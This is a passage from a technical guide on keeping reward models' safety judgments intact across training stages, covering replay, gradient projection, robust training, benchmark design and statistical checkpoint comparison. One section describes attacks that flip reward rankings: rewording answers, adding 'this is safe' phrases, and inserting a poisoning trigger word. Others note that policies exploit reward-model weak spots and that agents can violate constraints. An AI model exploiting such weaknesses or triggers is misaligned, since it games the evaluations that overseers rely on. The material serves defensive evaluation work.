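Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. An unsafe answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, while a safe alternative with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety score of 1 gets 0.5. If later training damages the safety model so that it gives the unsafe answer a safety score of 0.7, that answer's reward rises to 0.63, above the safe answer's. Any safety score above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, would give the unsafe answer the higher reward.

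The safety model still ranks this pair correctly, with scores of 1 and 0.7, so its pairwise accuracy would not change. If β = 0.1 and the policy starts out giving the two answers equally often, the fully trained policy would choose the unsafe one 79% of the time, compared with 0.7% under the undamaged scores.

Other ways of combining the scores respond differently to the same damage:

| Safety score of the unsafe answer | Product | Meta's rule, untagged prompt | Safety score alone |
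|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Safe alternative, for comparison | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The product preserves the ranking after a small error that gets past Meta's threshold, but not after a larger one. Using the safety score alone preserves the ranking here, but it would reward a needless refusal as much as the useful safe answer.

A more helpful safe alternative also means the product can still rank the two answers correctly despite a larger error in the safety score. If the alternative's helpfulness were 0.8, the unsafe answer would need a safety score of 0.89 to win. A helpfulness model that has learned to undervalue careful refusals therefore weakens the protection, even if the safety model is intact.

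OpenAI compared this approach with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the formula's effect. Yuan and colleagues tested policies and did not examine what happens when a reward model regresses.

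A developer who uses a product should therefore track the absolute safety scores of known unsafe answers as well as how the safety model ranks them.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Orthogonal gradient descent changes the update itself. At each step, the developer computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs, g_new, and another from a batch of old pairs, g_ref. If their inner product is positive, the update helps both and goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the method subtracts the part of g_new that conflicts:

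g_proj = g_new − [(g_new · g_ref) / ‖g_ref‖²] g_ref

With two weights, let g_new = (−3, 1) and g_ref = (1, 1). Their inner product is −2 and the squared length of g_ref is 2, so the projected gradient is (−3, 1) + (1, 1) = (−2, 2). For a learning rate of 0.1, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

| Update | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Projected | −0.8 | 0 |

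The projection here gives up a fifth of the progress on the new data to keep the loss on the old data unchanged. Like replay, it adds the old gradient to the new one, but replay adds a fixed amount, whereas projection adds just enough to cancel the conflict at that step. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection leaves no gradient, and the model learns nothing from that batch.

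The calculation ignores curvature, so the old loss can still rise over many steps. Noise is probably the larger problem. In the earlier example of two opposed gradients that are mostly noise, projection would remove only about 1% of the movement against the old objective. Larger batches of old pairs would make projection more effective.

*HPSv3++* used this method to extend an image reward model to the output of a newer image generator. The table gives the reward model's pairwise accuracy before and after the projected stage.

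| Test pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old preference data | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| New data, visual quality | 67.2 | 74.7 |
| New data, match to the prompt | 67.4 | 79.8 |

Losing 1.1 points on the old data is a good trade for gaining 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new data. But the researchers report no run with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so readers can't tell how much the projection contributed. They also used a very low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) and a single pass, which would limit forgetting even without the projection. The old batches held only two pairs per GPU, so their gradients were probably noisy.

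The spread of scores changed more than the accuracy did. The average standard deviation of scores within a prompt went from 3.53 to 3.65 for images from an older generator, but doubled from 2.79 to 5.63 for images from the newer one. The old distinctions kept their absolute size but became smaller relative to the new ones. In a text reward model, new preferences could then outweigh old safety judgments if a pipeline rescales all rewards together.

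The researchers call the extra compute negligible, but each step needs a second forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the work when the batches are the same size. The method also needs the old pairs throughout. A developer who has them should try replay first and keep projection only if it does better with the same compute.

### Preparing a model for later training

All of these protections work only if whoever runs the later stage cooperates. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead change the earlier stage so that ordinary fine-tuning does less damage afterwards.

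Their method trains a policy to do well even after the worst change that later training could make, as long as the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of where it was. That worst change moves probability towards low-reward answers. The policy's expected reward therefore gives way to

−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

where the average runs over the policy's own answers and a smaller λ gives low rewards more influence. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, and another earns 0.9 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training prefers the second, whose average is 0.81. With λ = 0.2, the robust objective gives them 0.80 and 0.44, so it prefers the consistent policy.

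The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety, some with this objective and others with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the robust models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. The robust Mistral model reached 56.2% accuracy in mathematics after fine-tuning, against 55.5% for the GRPO model, so its higher refusal rate was not due to learning less from the new data.

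The clearest figures come from a test without safety data. Two models with 73% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark were then trained identically on code. The GRPO model's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3%, while the robust model's, with λ = 2, fell only to 64.5%. Their coding scores were almost the same. Of the seven values of λ tested, 2 gave the best result, and the other six also finished above GRPO, one of them only barely.

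Robust training needs no more computation than GRPO, but it has to happen before later training damages the safety judgments. It also works well with replay. When Sabbaghi and colleagues included new answers to 5% of the safety prompts in the later mathematics training, the robust model kept more of its safety reward than the GRPO model did with the same replay.

The formula does not apply directly to a scalar reward model, which has no probability distribution over answers to make robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a closer fit, because it favours weights that keep the loss low when they are changed slightly. In the policy experiments, it preserved safety better than plain GRPO but less well than the robust objective.

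Another option is a loss that requires a larger margin on clear cases. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models with −log σ(m − c), where m is the margin and c is larger when raters had a stronger preference. With c = 2, a safety pair that has reached a margin of 2 still has a gradient weight of 0.5, compared with 0.12 without c, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta added c to improve accuracy. Neither approach has been tested as a way to reduce forgetting in reward models.

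The need is also less pressing for reward models. Developers often release a policy for others to fine-tune, but they usually control the reward model's later training stages and can replay the old pairs.

### Matching the protection to the cause

| Cause of the loss | Protection to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The later stage leaves out safety pairs | Replay, or one shuffled stage if all the data exists already | A small old set needs many repeats |
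| The model still recognises harm but no longer ranks it correctly | A short final stage of safety pairs | It can increase needless refusals |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict | Separate reward models | The combined reward can still favour an unsafe answer |
| The policy writes unfamiliar answers | New labels on those answers | Labelling is slow and expensive |
| The safety standard has changed | Corrected labels on the affected pairs | Replay and projection would preserve the old standard |
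| Someone else will fine-tune the model without the old data | Robust training beforehand | The evidence covers policies only |

Orthogonal gradient descent is not a first choice in any row, because it needs the old pairs just as replay does and no controlled result supports it. It may be worth testing when replay protects the safety margins but slows learning on the new data too much.

A new training round can introduce unfamiliar answers and also leave out safety pairs. Replaying old safety pairs would then preserve the old judgments, but the model would still misjudge an unfamiliar answer such as a harmful recipe that includes an apology. The developer would need to label some of those recipes and mix them with the old pairs.

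## Choosing test pairs that can reveal a lost judgment

To check whether replay or any other protection worked, a developer needs test pairs that the reward model would rank differently if it lost a safety judgment. A general benchmark's average score can hide such a loss. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge, a language model that picks the best answer instead of scoring each one. They then updated it on five batches of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. The judge's safety accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, but its average fell only from 66.9 to 65.2 because all five other categories improved.

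Before the updates, the judge did relatively well on safety items whose correct answer contained a refusal, but afterwards it did relatively badly on them. Only a test set that records the right behaviour for each item can show this change.

### Building the set before training starts

The developer should assemble the test set before the first stage of reward model training. A set written later tends to cover the failures people have already noticed, and by then some of its prompts may be in the training data. For each pair, the developer should record the right behaviour, the type of harm, the language, the source of both answers and the version of the guidelines behind the label.

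Related pairs have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, because training on one version can teach the model the answer to another. Xu and colleagues presented each RewardBench 2 item four times, with the answers in different positions, and kept all four versions together when they divided the benchmark into a part for repairing the judge and a part for testing it. Paraphrases, translations and different answers to one prompt need the same treatment.

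To repair the damaged judge, they trained it for 24 steps on 300 randomly chosen items, of which about 70 would have concerned safety. Its accuracy on 180 held-out safety items rose from 49.6% to 80.6%. When they chose the training items with their own method instead, accuracy reached 86.9%. But the held-out items came from the same benchmark as the repair data, so the judge may partly have learned what that benchmark's refusals look like. A second test set, with pairs from another source, would show how far the recovery extends beyond that benchmark.

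Public benchmarks are also becoming training material. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 subsets to develop instructions for judges, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses the first 130 examples in each category of the original RewardBench as training data. Both test on the remaining examples, which is fair within each study. But a developer who later collects data from many sources may include benchmark pairs without noticing.

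A private set reduces this risk, but before every stage the developer still has to search the new data, including synthetic and replayed pairs, for exact and near copies of the test prompts. When the reward model fails a test pair, the remedy is to write new training pairs about the same kind of request, without adding the failed pair to the training data. Holding back part of the set until the final checkpoint also helps, since repeated decisions based on the same pairs gradually fit the model to them.

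### Why the tests need both directions

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. In four of its five safety subsets, the preferred response is a refusal. One of these is built on Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should decline. The fifth subset uses XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, so the preferred response is a useful answer.

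The table gives accuracy for five of the tested models. Its last column weights all 740 pairs equally, so its totals differ from the published averages by up to about 5 points.

| Model | Type | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, refuse | XSTest, answer | Do-Not-Answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | scalar | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| Tulu 2 70B | DPO | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
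| StableLM 2 12B | DPO | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| UltraRM 13B | scalar | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 37.5 | 58.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | DPO | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 | 25.7 | 58.2 |

UltraRM and Zephyr have almost the same total score, but Zephyr ranked 61 of the 100 offensive pairs correctly and UltraRM only 21. If a training stage changed a model's results from one of these patterns to the other, the total would barely change.

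A model that always preferred a refusal would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%, and beat both of them. If half the pairs called for a refusal and half for an answer, it would still get half right. The developer should therefore report accuracy on the two kinds of pairs separately and require both to hold. UltraRM and StableLM need opposite corrections. UltraRM was right on 39% of the pairs that call for a refusal and 95% of those that call for an answer, while StableLM was right on 89% and 57%.

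Reporting both directions also makes a repair easier to judge. *BiArbiter* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that scores text and images, went through a late stage of targeted repair. Its accuracy on XSTest's harmless prompts rose by 6.8 percentage points, or 17 pairs, and its rankings were still correct for 96.1% of the prompts that should be refused. Without the second figure, the gain could mean only that the model had become more permissive.

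Pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one makes the test stricter. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of chat models, uses two benchmarks built this way, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. For a reward model, one pair could be "Which household cleaners make a toxic gas?" and "Which household cleaners should I never store together?" If the model gets credit only when it ranks the answers to both prompts correctly, a model that always prefers refusals scores zero.

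### Where the benchmarks stand now

The top safety scores on the original RewardBench are already close to the maximum. The model that Li and colleagues trained with safety rules led the safety leaderboard in January 2025 with 95.1%. Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released that year, but its safety category is not much harder for the best reward models. In their published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1, and a safety score of 96.7. An older Skywork model based on Gemma 2 has the highest safety score among the leading models, 96.9, and an average of 75.3. Two general-purpose language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, scored 88.1 and 89.5 on safety.

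The safety category can reveal regressions despite near-perfect scores, since the judge that Xu and colleagues updated lost 31 points on it. Its bigger limitation is that the correct answer in every item declines the request, wholly or in part, and the wrong ones comply. A reward model that ranked every refusal first would therefore do very well, and the category could not show that the model had started to favour needless refusals. RM-Bench tests for both wrongful compliance and needless refusals. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts 284 RM-Bench prompts that call for a refusal and 157 that sound alarming but deserve an answer, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

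Even a carefully checked benchmark contains some bad labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six RewardBench 2 safety items as wrong or subjective, the fewest in any of the five subsets it reviewed. In one, the answer labeled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while an answer labeled wrong outlines a piece of fan fiction. The best reward models make only about 14 errors, so six bad labels matter much more for them than for a model that makes 100. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page has item-level results from 188 models and judges. Developers can use these results to find items that nearly every strong model gets wrong, then check the labels before reusing the items.

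A reward model's safety score also depends on how many answers it has to compare. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results on the RMB benchmark for generative reward models, which write out a judgment. CompassJudger-2-7B got 80.3% of safety items right when comparing two answers, but 68.2% when picking the best of several (best-of-n). For a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 63.5% and 45.3%. Some of the drop occurs because each extra answer is another chance to make a mistake. But a policy also produces many different answers to a prompt, so a good test item for the toxic-gas request would compare the refusal with a plain recipe, a recipe that opens with an apology, and a refusal that names the key ingredient.

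### Changes of wording

A reward model can rank a pair correctly and then reverse its ranking when someone rewords the answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this failure precisely. Start with a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Change the wording to x′, z⁺ and z⁻ while keeping the substance and the order in which people would rank the answers. The reward model is unstable on the pair if

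r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) but r(x′, z⁺) < r(x′, z⁻)

The researchers looked for such reversals in four scalar reward models, including the Skywork model with the highest RewardBench 2 average above. They used three methods:

- They found the words that most affected each score and had GPT-4o replace them with close equivalents, repeating this until the ranking reversed.
- They added a warning that the answer might be harmful to the better answer, and a statement that the answer was safe to the worse one.
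- In a reward model that earlier researchers had deliberately poisoned during training, they inserted the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt.

All four models had safety pairs that could be reversed. The study built its altered test sets from successful reversals, so the 0% accuracy on them doesn't measure how often reversals happen. Searching until a ranking reverses finds the worst cases. To measure a rate that is comparable across checkpoints, a developer needs to choose a fixed set of rewordings before training, then count how many correctly ranked pairs each one reverses. ReWordBench, which adds typos and paraphrases to RewardBench, could supply such changes.

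The researchers also tried to detect reversals from the model's hidden representations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns a hidden representation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each pair, they took the difference between the two answers' features and trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from originals. On paraphrased safety pairs for the Llama-based Skywork model, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9%, about chance, when it used the raw hidden representation.

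That is a large difference, but instability may not explain all of it. GPT-4o rewrote the altered answers but not the originals, so the classifier could partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. A fairer test would include GPT-4o paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged. The method also needs an autoencoder for each reward model, and another training stage could change the features it relies on. For finding regressions, scoring the reworded pairs directly takes less work and is easier to interpret.

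Wrong rankings were harder to repair than to detect. For this model, a small learned correction to the scores restored the right ranking on 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases, but on only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs.

### Other ways to divide the pairs

Dividing the test pairs by harm category as well can reveal a stage that weakens judgments about fraud but leaves those about weapons intact. Li and colleagues describe published lists of 14 and 19 categories. Which list is used matters less than keeping it the same throughout and including both necessary and unnecessary refusals in every category.

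RewardBench and RewardBench 2 do not report safety scores by affected group, so the developer has to write these pairs. The simplest way is to change only the group named in the prompt and answers. These pairs are worth including because biased forgetting in the Llama 2 experiments was worst for statements about Muslims, and an exhaustive token search found reward models that gave very low scores to words for identity groups.

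M-RewardBench is a multilingual version of RewardBench. Developers can also translate a private test set to compare the same judgment across languages. Fluent speakers need to check the labels, because a literal translation can make a clear request ambiguous.

Borderline cases need a written standard. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives separate instructions for harmful and harmless requests. A good refusal has to be immediate and leak no usable detail, while a harmless question deserves a direct and correct answer. If neither answer in a pair is fully acceptable, the preferred one can be the one with the less serious violation. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) builds test pairs ordered by severity. If reviewers still disagree after applying the standard, the pair belongs in a separate group, where the developer tracks changes in the margin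 without treating either ranking as wrong.

Finally, the set needs answers from the current policy, because fixed answers cannot reveal distribution shift. The developer can add a fresh batch after each round of policy training and keep the old ones. Scores on the fixed core are comparable over time, but a lower score on the fresh batch may mean only that the new answers are harder to rank.

The number of test pairs of each kind determines how low a flip rate the test can reliably detect. If a later stage flips 5% of the pairs of some kind, a random sample of 60 such pairs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one flip. For a flip rate of 2%, it takes about 150 pairs. Testing twelve harm categories in two directions, with 60 pairs for each combination, takes 1,440 pairs. Repeating this in five languages would take 7,200, so most developers will have to test languages and affected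 groups on a smaller selection of categories.

### From pair tests to the policy

Good results on test pairs do not guarantee a good policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) selected nine reward models with high RewardBench scores. They used each one to choose between answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama on those choices with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting policies.

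Among these top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine policies scored below the original, but by less than the margin of error.

This is weaker evidence against safety tests than it appears. Nine models with similar benchmark scores are a poor sample for estimating a correlation, which could be negative among them but positive across all reward models. Frick and colleagues had also removed unsafe prompts from the data, and the votes measured which answers people liked, so the experiment could not show whether a reward model with better safety judgments produces a safer policy.

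They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. The categories covered ordinary requests, such as coding and mathematics, but the same reasoning supports checking accuracy on the worst safety group before the average.

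Malik and colleagues later had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks, none of which tests safety. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers.

Benchmark scores were less closely linked to reinforcement learning results. The nine reward models that raised their policy's average from 54.1 to about 60 had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7. Three others, deliberately trained on reversed preferences, scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. Pair tests therefore identified the badly broken reward models but could not rank the decent ones. This gives developers some reason to trust pair tests for finding large losses, and a reason to check for smaller ones by training a policy.

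### A short check with a policy

Best-of-n sampling is the check that takes less compute, because it requires no policy training. The developer samples 16 answers from the current policy to each of several hundred held-out prompts and scores them with the reward model from before the new stage and the one from after it. The developer then compares how many of each version's top-scoring answers are harmful or needlessly refuse. This check can find bad answers that nobody thought to put in a test pair.

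Suppose the policy refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and otherwise supplies a recipe. Sixteen samples then have a 15% chance of including a recipe. A reward model that prefers refusals would almost never rank a recipe first, but one that had reversed the judgment would do so for about 30 of 200 prompts, or about 8 with only four samples per prompt. If the policy rarely misbehaves, the developer can add answers from an older checkpoint. Malik and colleagues similarly used a weaker model to write the answers in their experiment, because stronger models gave too many correct answers to tell the reward models apart.

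Best-of-n applies only mild optimization pressure. Choosing the best of 16 answers shifts the distribution of answers by at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. The small policies that Wolf and colleagues trained collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. If the new reward model passes the best-of-n test, a short reinforcement learning run is the closer test. The developer trains two copies of the same policy, one with the old reward model and one with the new, using the same prompts, seeds and penalty β, and compares them at the same KL divergence.

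Both policies then answer dangerous prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses about 1,000 difficult harmless prompts and a set of toxic prompts, both from OR-Bench, and detects refusals by matching text patterns. Pattern matching is quick, but it doesn't show whether an answer is safe. For example, it could count a harmful recipe that opens with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) avoids this mistake by instructing judges to count a disclaimer followed by harmful content as an answer.

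AI judges are less reliable at assessing harmful compliance than needless refusals. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about needless refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but only weakly about harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356). Several models also refused far more harmless prompts on XSTest than on OR-Bench. A developer should therefore use more than one set of harmless prompts and have people read the answers the judges disagree on.

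## Comparing checkpoints to find silent regressions

A reward model can lose a whole group of safety judgments while its average accuracy stays the same or rises. To find such a silent regression, the developer has to compare the checkpoints' results on each test pair, using the same test pairs throughout training.

Researchers first found this problem in other kinds of model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an image that an old classifier labels correctly and its replacement labels wrongly. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language tasks even after very slight changes to training, and *FlipGuard* (2024) applied the idea to preference training. Newer models are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from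 nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Its measure of violations fell in five of the newer models and rose in four.

### Scoring the same pairs after every stage

After each training stage, the developer scores every test pair and saves both answers' scores and the pair's category. The prompt template, numerical precision and maximum length have to stay the same across stages, since changing any of them can change the scores even without training. If the developer has deliberately changed the safety standard, the affected pairs need new labels before the comparison.

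Scoring one checkpoint twice is an easy way to test the setup. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a language model with exactly the same command, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Switching hardware or serving software, which in theory makes no difference, changed up to 2.8%. In a language model, a tiny rounding error can change one word and then everything after it. A scalar reward model generates no text, so rounding should flip only pairs whose margins are very close to zero. If a rerun flips other pairs, the developer should look for a bug before attributing flips to a training stage.

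Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs. A safety stage produces one checkpoint, and the coding stage that follows it produces another.

| Category | Pairs | Correct after safety stage | Correct after coding stage | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic substances, should refuse | 50 | 45 | 25 | 22 | 2 |
| Other dangerous requests, should refuse | 250 | 230 | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| Alarming but harmless, should answer | 200 | 170 | 176 | 8 | 14 |
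| Coding | 300 | 270 | 285 | 4 | 19 |
| General chat | 200 | 185 | 186 | 7 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50 | 50 |

Overall accuracy was 90% at both checkpoints, but accuracy on toxic substances fell from 90% to 50%, which is chance. The reward model offset this loss by judging 20 more pairs correctly across the other categories. A separate safety average would not have made the drop much easier to notice, because accuracy on the 500 safety pairs fell only from 89.0% to 85.8%.

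A longer pipeline adds a column for each stage, so the developer has to choose which earlier column to compare with the latest. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) defines backward transfer as the change since the model finished training on a task, and forgetting as the fall from its best accuracy on that task. Suppose a category scored 80% after its own stage, 90% after the next one and 82% now. Backward transfer is +2 points, which hides the 8 points of forgetting. The best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so this measure tends to overstate forgetting slightly. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can miss a regression, because several losses that are each too small to notice can add up.

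### Counting flips with McNemar's test

Accuracy can change little even when many judgments change. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) compares checkpoints of the language model Olmo 3 7B on 2,719 biomedical questions. Over the last tenth of training, the model gained 218 correct answers and lost 171, so about one question in seven flipped between right and wrong while accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, in updates that improved a language model only slightly, so a nearly unchanged average doesn't rule out regressions.

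Suppose the next stage loses 60 of the 1,000 pairs and gains 35, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the pairs that both checkpoints rank correctly and those that both rank wrongly. If the stage made the model neither better nor worse overall, each of the 95 flips would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

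(b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 35)²/95 ≈ 6.6

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01).

Both checkpoints scored the same 1,000 pairs, so the more familiar calculation, which assumes two separate samples of 1,000, is wrong here because it allows for one sample being harder than the other. It gives a standard error for the difference of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.875 × 0.125/1,000), or 1.41 points. A fall of 2.5 points is then only about 1.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.08), and many people would dismiss it.

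When Kübler and colleagues stored some of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's intermediate values at lower precision, its accuracy on 25,282 test items fell by 0.79 percentage points. That fall is about 4.2 standard errors using the paired standard error of 0.19 points, but only 1.8 if the accuracies are treated as independent, which gives a standard error of about 0.44 points. They recommend an exact, one-sided McNemar test, which looks only for declines. It calculates the probability of seeing at least the observed number of losses if losses and gains were equally likely. For 60 items that changed from right to wrong and 35 that changed from wrong to right, it gives p ≈ 0.007.

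Another compressed version of the same model flipped almost as many answers (8.7%, against 9.0%) with no loss of accuracy. A high flip count is therefore weak evidence of damage, but it is still a good reason to read the pairs. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often successive versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or abstaining, and using the result to find requests that need inspection. With a reward model, someone should read every lost safety pair, because a new correct judgment about fraud does not make up for a lost one about toxic gas.

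Some flips come from pairs on which the model was more or less guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of these chance flips and subtracts them. For a choice between two answers, the expected share of pairs lost by chance is (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after. If both accuracies are 90%, that is 1% of pairs, or 10 of the 50 losses in the table. The formula assumes that the model's guesses before and after are unrelated. Successive checkpoints of one reward model probably repeat many of their guesses, so the correction is likely to be too large. It removes equal numbers of losses and gains, so it does not affect the net change.

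### Testing many categories at once

On all 1,000 pairs in the table, McNemar's statistic is zero because the 50 losses cancel the 50 gains. On toxic substances alone, chance would produce 22 or more losses in 24 flips about twice in 100,000 tries. The developer therefore has to test the categories separately, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 24 independent categories, each tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

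The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.2% for 24 categories. A category with losses and no gains then needs nine losses to trigger an alarm, since the probability that nine coin tosses all land heads is 1/512. Without the correction, five losses would be enough. In a category of 60 pairs, nine losses is 15%, so the corrected test detects only large regressions.

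Kübler and colleagues offer another test for damage that affects only one task. They compute (b − c)/√(b + c) for each task and keep the largest value. They then simulate each task's flips as coin tosses many times, and count how often the largest simulated value is at least as high. In the example, the value for toxic substances is 4.1, and the next highest is 0.5. In their simulations, this test worked best when a single task had declined, while pooling all the items worked best when the decline was spread across tasks. A developer doesn't know in advance which kind of decline will occur, so it makes sense to run both tests.

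A looser threshold, such as a p-value below 5%, is enough for choosing which categories to test again. The developer can write new pairs of the same kind for each of these categories and score them with both checkpoints. The loss should appear again if it is real, and usually won't if it was due to chance. Before training begins, the developer should list the few categories in which any loss would be serious, so that nobody chooses them after seeing the results.

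### How many pairs a category needs

If a stage loses 5% of judgments, 59 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, because the chance of seeing none is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The earlier checkpoint must have ranked all 59 correctly, since only correct judgments can be lost. If its accuracy was 90%, the category needs 66 pairs in total.

Seeing one loss is much easier than showing that accuracy has fallen. If f is the share of pairs that flip and δ is the net fall, an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided 5% test takes about

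N = f × (1.64 + 0.84)²/δ²

pairs. For a net fall of 5 points, that is about 170 pairs if the stage loses 6% and gains 1%, but about 370 if it loses 10% and gains 5%. Flips in both directions add noise.

Pairs that never flip add nothing to McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them to save compute. They ran a language model ten times on a large knowledge benchmark, with slight randomisation, and found that it got nearly half the questions always right or always wrong. The remaining questions contained 86% and 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Removing the stable questions saves useful compute when each one requires a long written answer. It saves less with a reward model, which scores a pair in a fraction of the time, and it would miss flips in previously stable judgments, which a safety team would most want to know about.

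### Watching margins shrink

Margins can give a warning before any pair flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tested whether the old version's confidence in its correct answers predicted which questions the new version would get wrong. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the old version was less confident on a question the new version got wrong than on one it still got right in 74% to 84% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The range was 55% to 70% on difficult mathematics and a nearly useless 44% to 64% on one coding benchmark.

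Ranking two fixed answers is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing a program, so small margins are probably a useful warning in reward models, though nobody seems to have measured how useful.

The developer can use this warning to make a rough forecast of how many pairs a later stage will flip. Suppose a coding stage lowered most margins in a category by about 0.3 without flipping any pairs, and 6 of the 50 pairs now have margins between 0 and 0.3. Another stage like it would flip about six pairs. The median margin and the number of pairs close to zero are more informative for this forecast than the average margin, which can rise while accuracy falls, as Bhandari and colleagues found on PKU-SafeRLHF.

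Raw margins from different checkpoints are not directly comparable, because training can stretch or shrink the whole scale. Dividing by the typical margin on a fixed set of ordinary pairs corrects for this:

| | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Median safety margin | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Median size of margins on ordinary pairs | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Rescaled safety margin | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The raw safety margin grew, but safety's weight relative to everything else the reward model scores fell by more than half. The developer should keep both figures, because the relative one matters if the pipeline normalises rewards and the raw one matters if it doesn't.

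The scores of single answers are even harder to compare. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten scalar output layers on the same data, on top of one frozen language model, and compared them on RewardBench. For safety pairs, the median variance between the ten was 5.14 for the chosen answer's score but only 0.85 for the margin, because much of the disagreement was a constant shift, which does not affect margins. That still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 20, in models that differ only in their last layer. One pair's margin is therefore noisy, and a drift is more convincing when most pairs in a category move the same way.

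### How much results change from run to run

McNemar's test compares two particular checkpoints, which is what a developer needs when choosing between them. It cannot show that one training recipe is better than another, because the same recipe with a different random seed might lose different judgments. The seed determines the order of the data within a stage and the initial values of any new weights.

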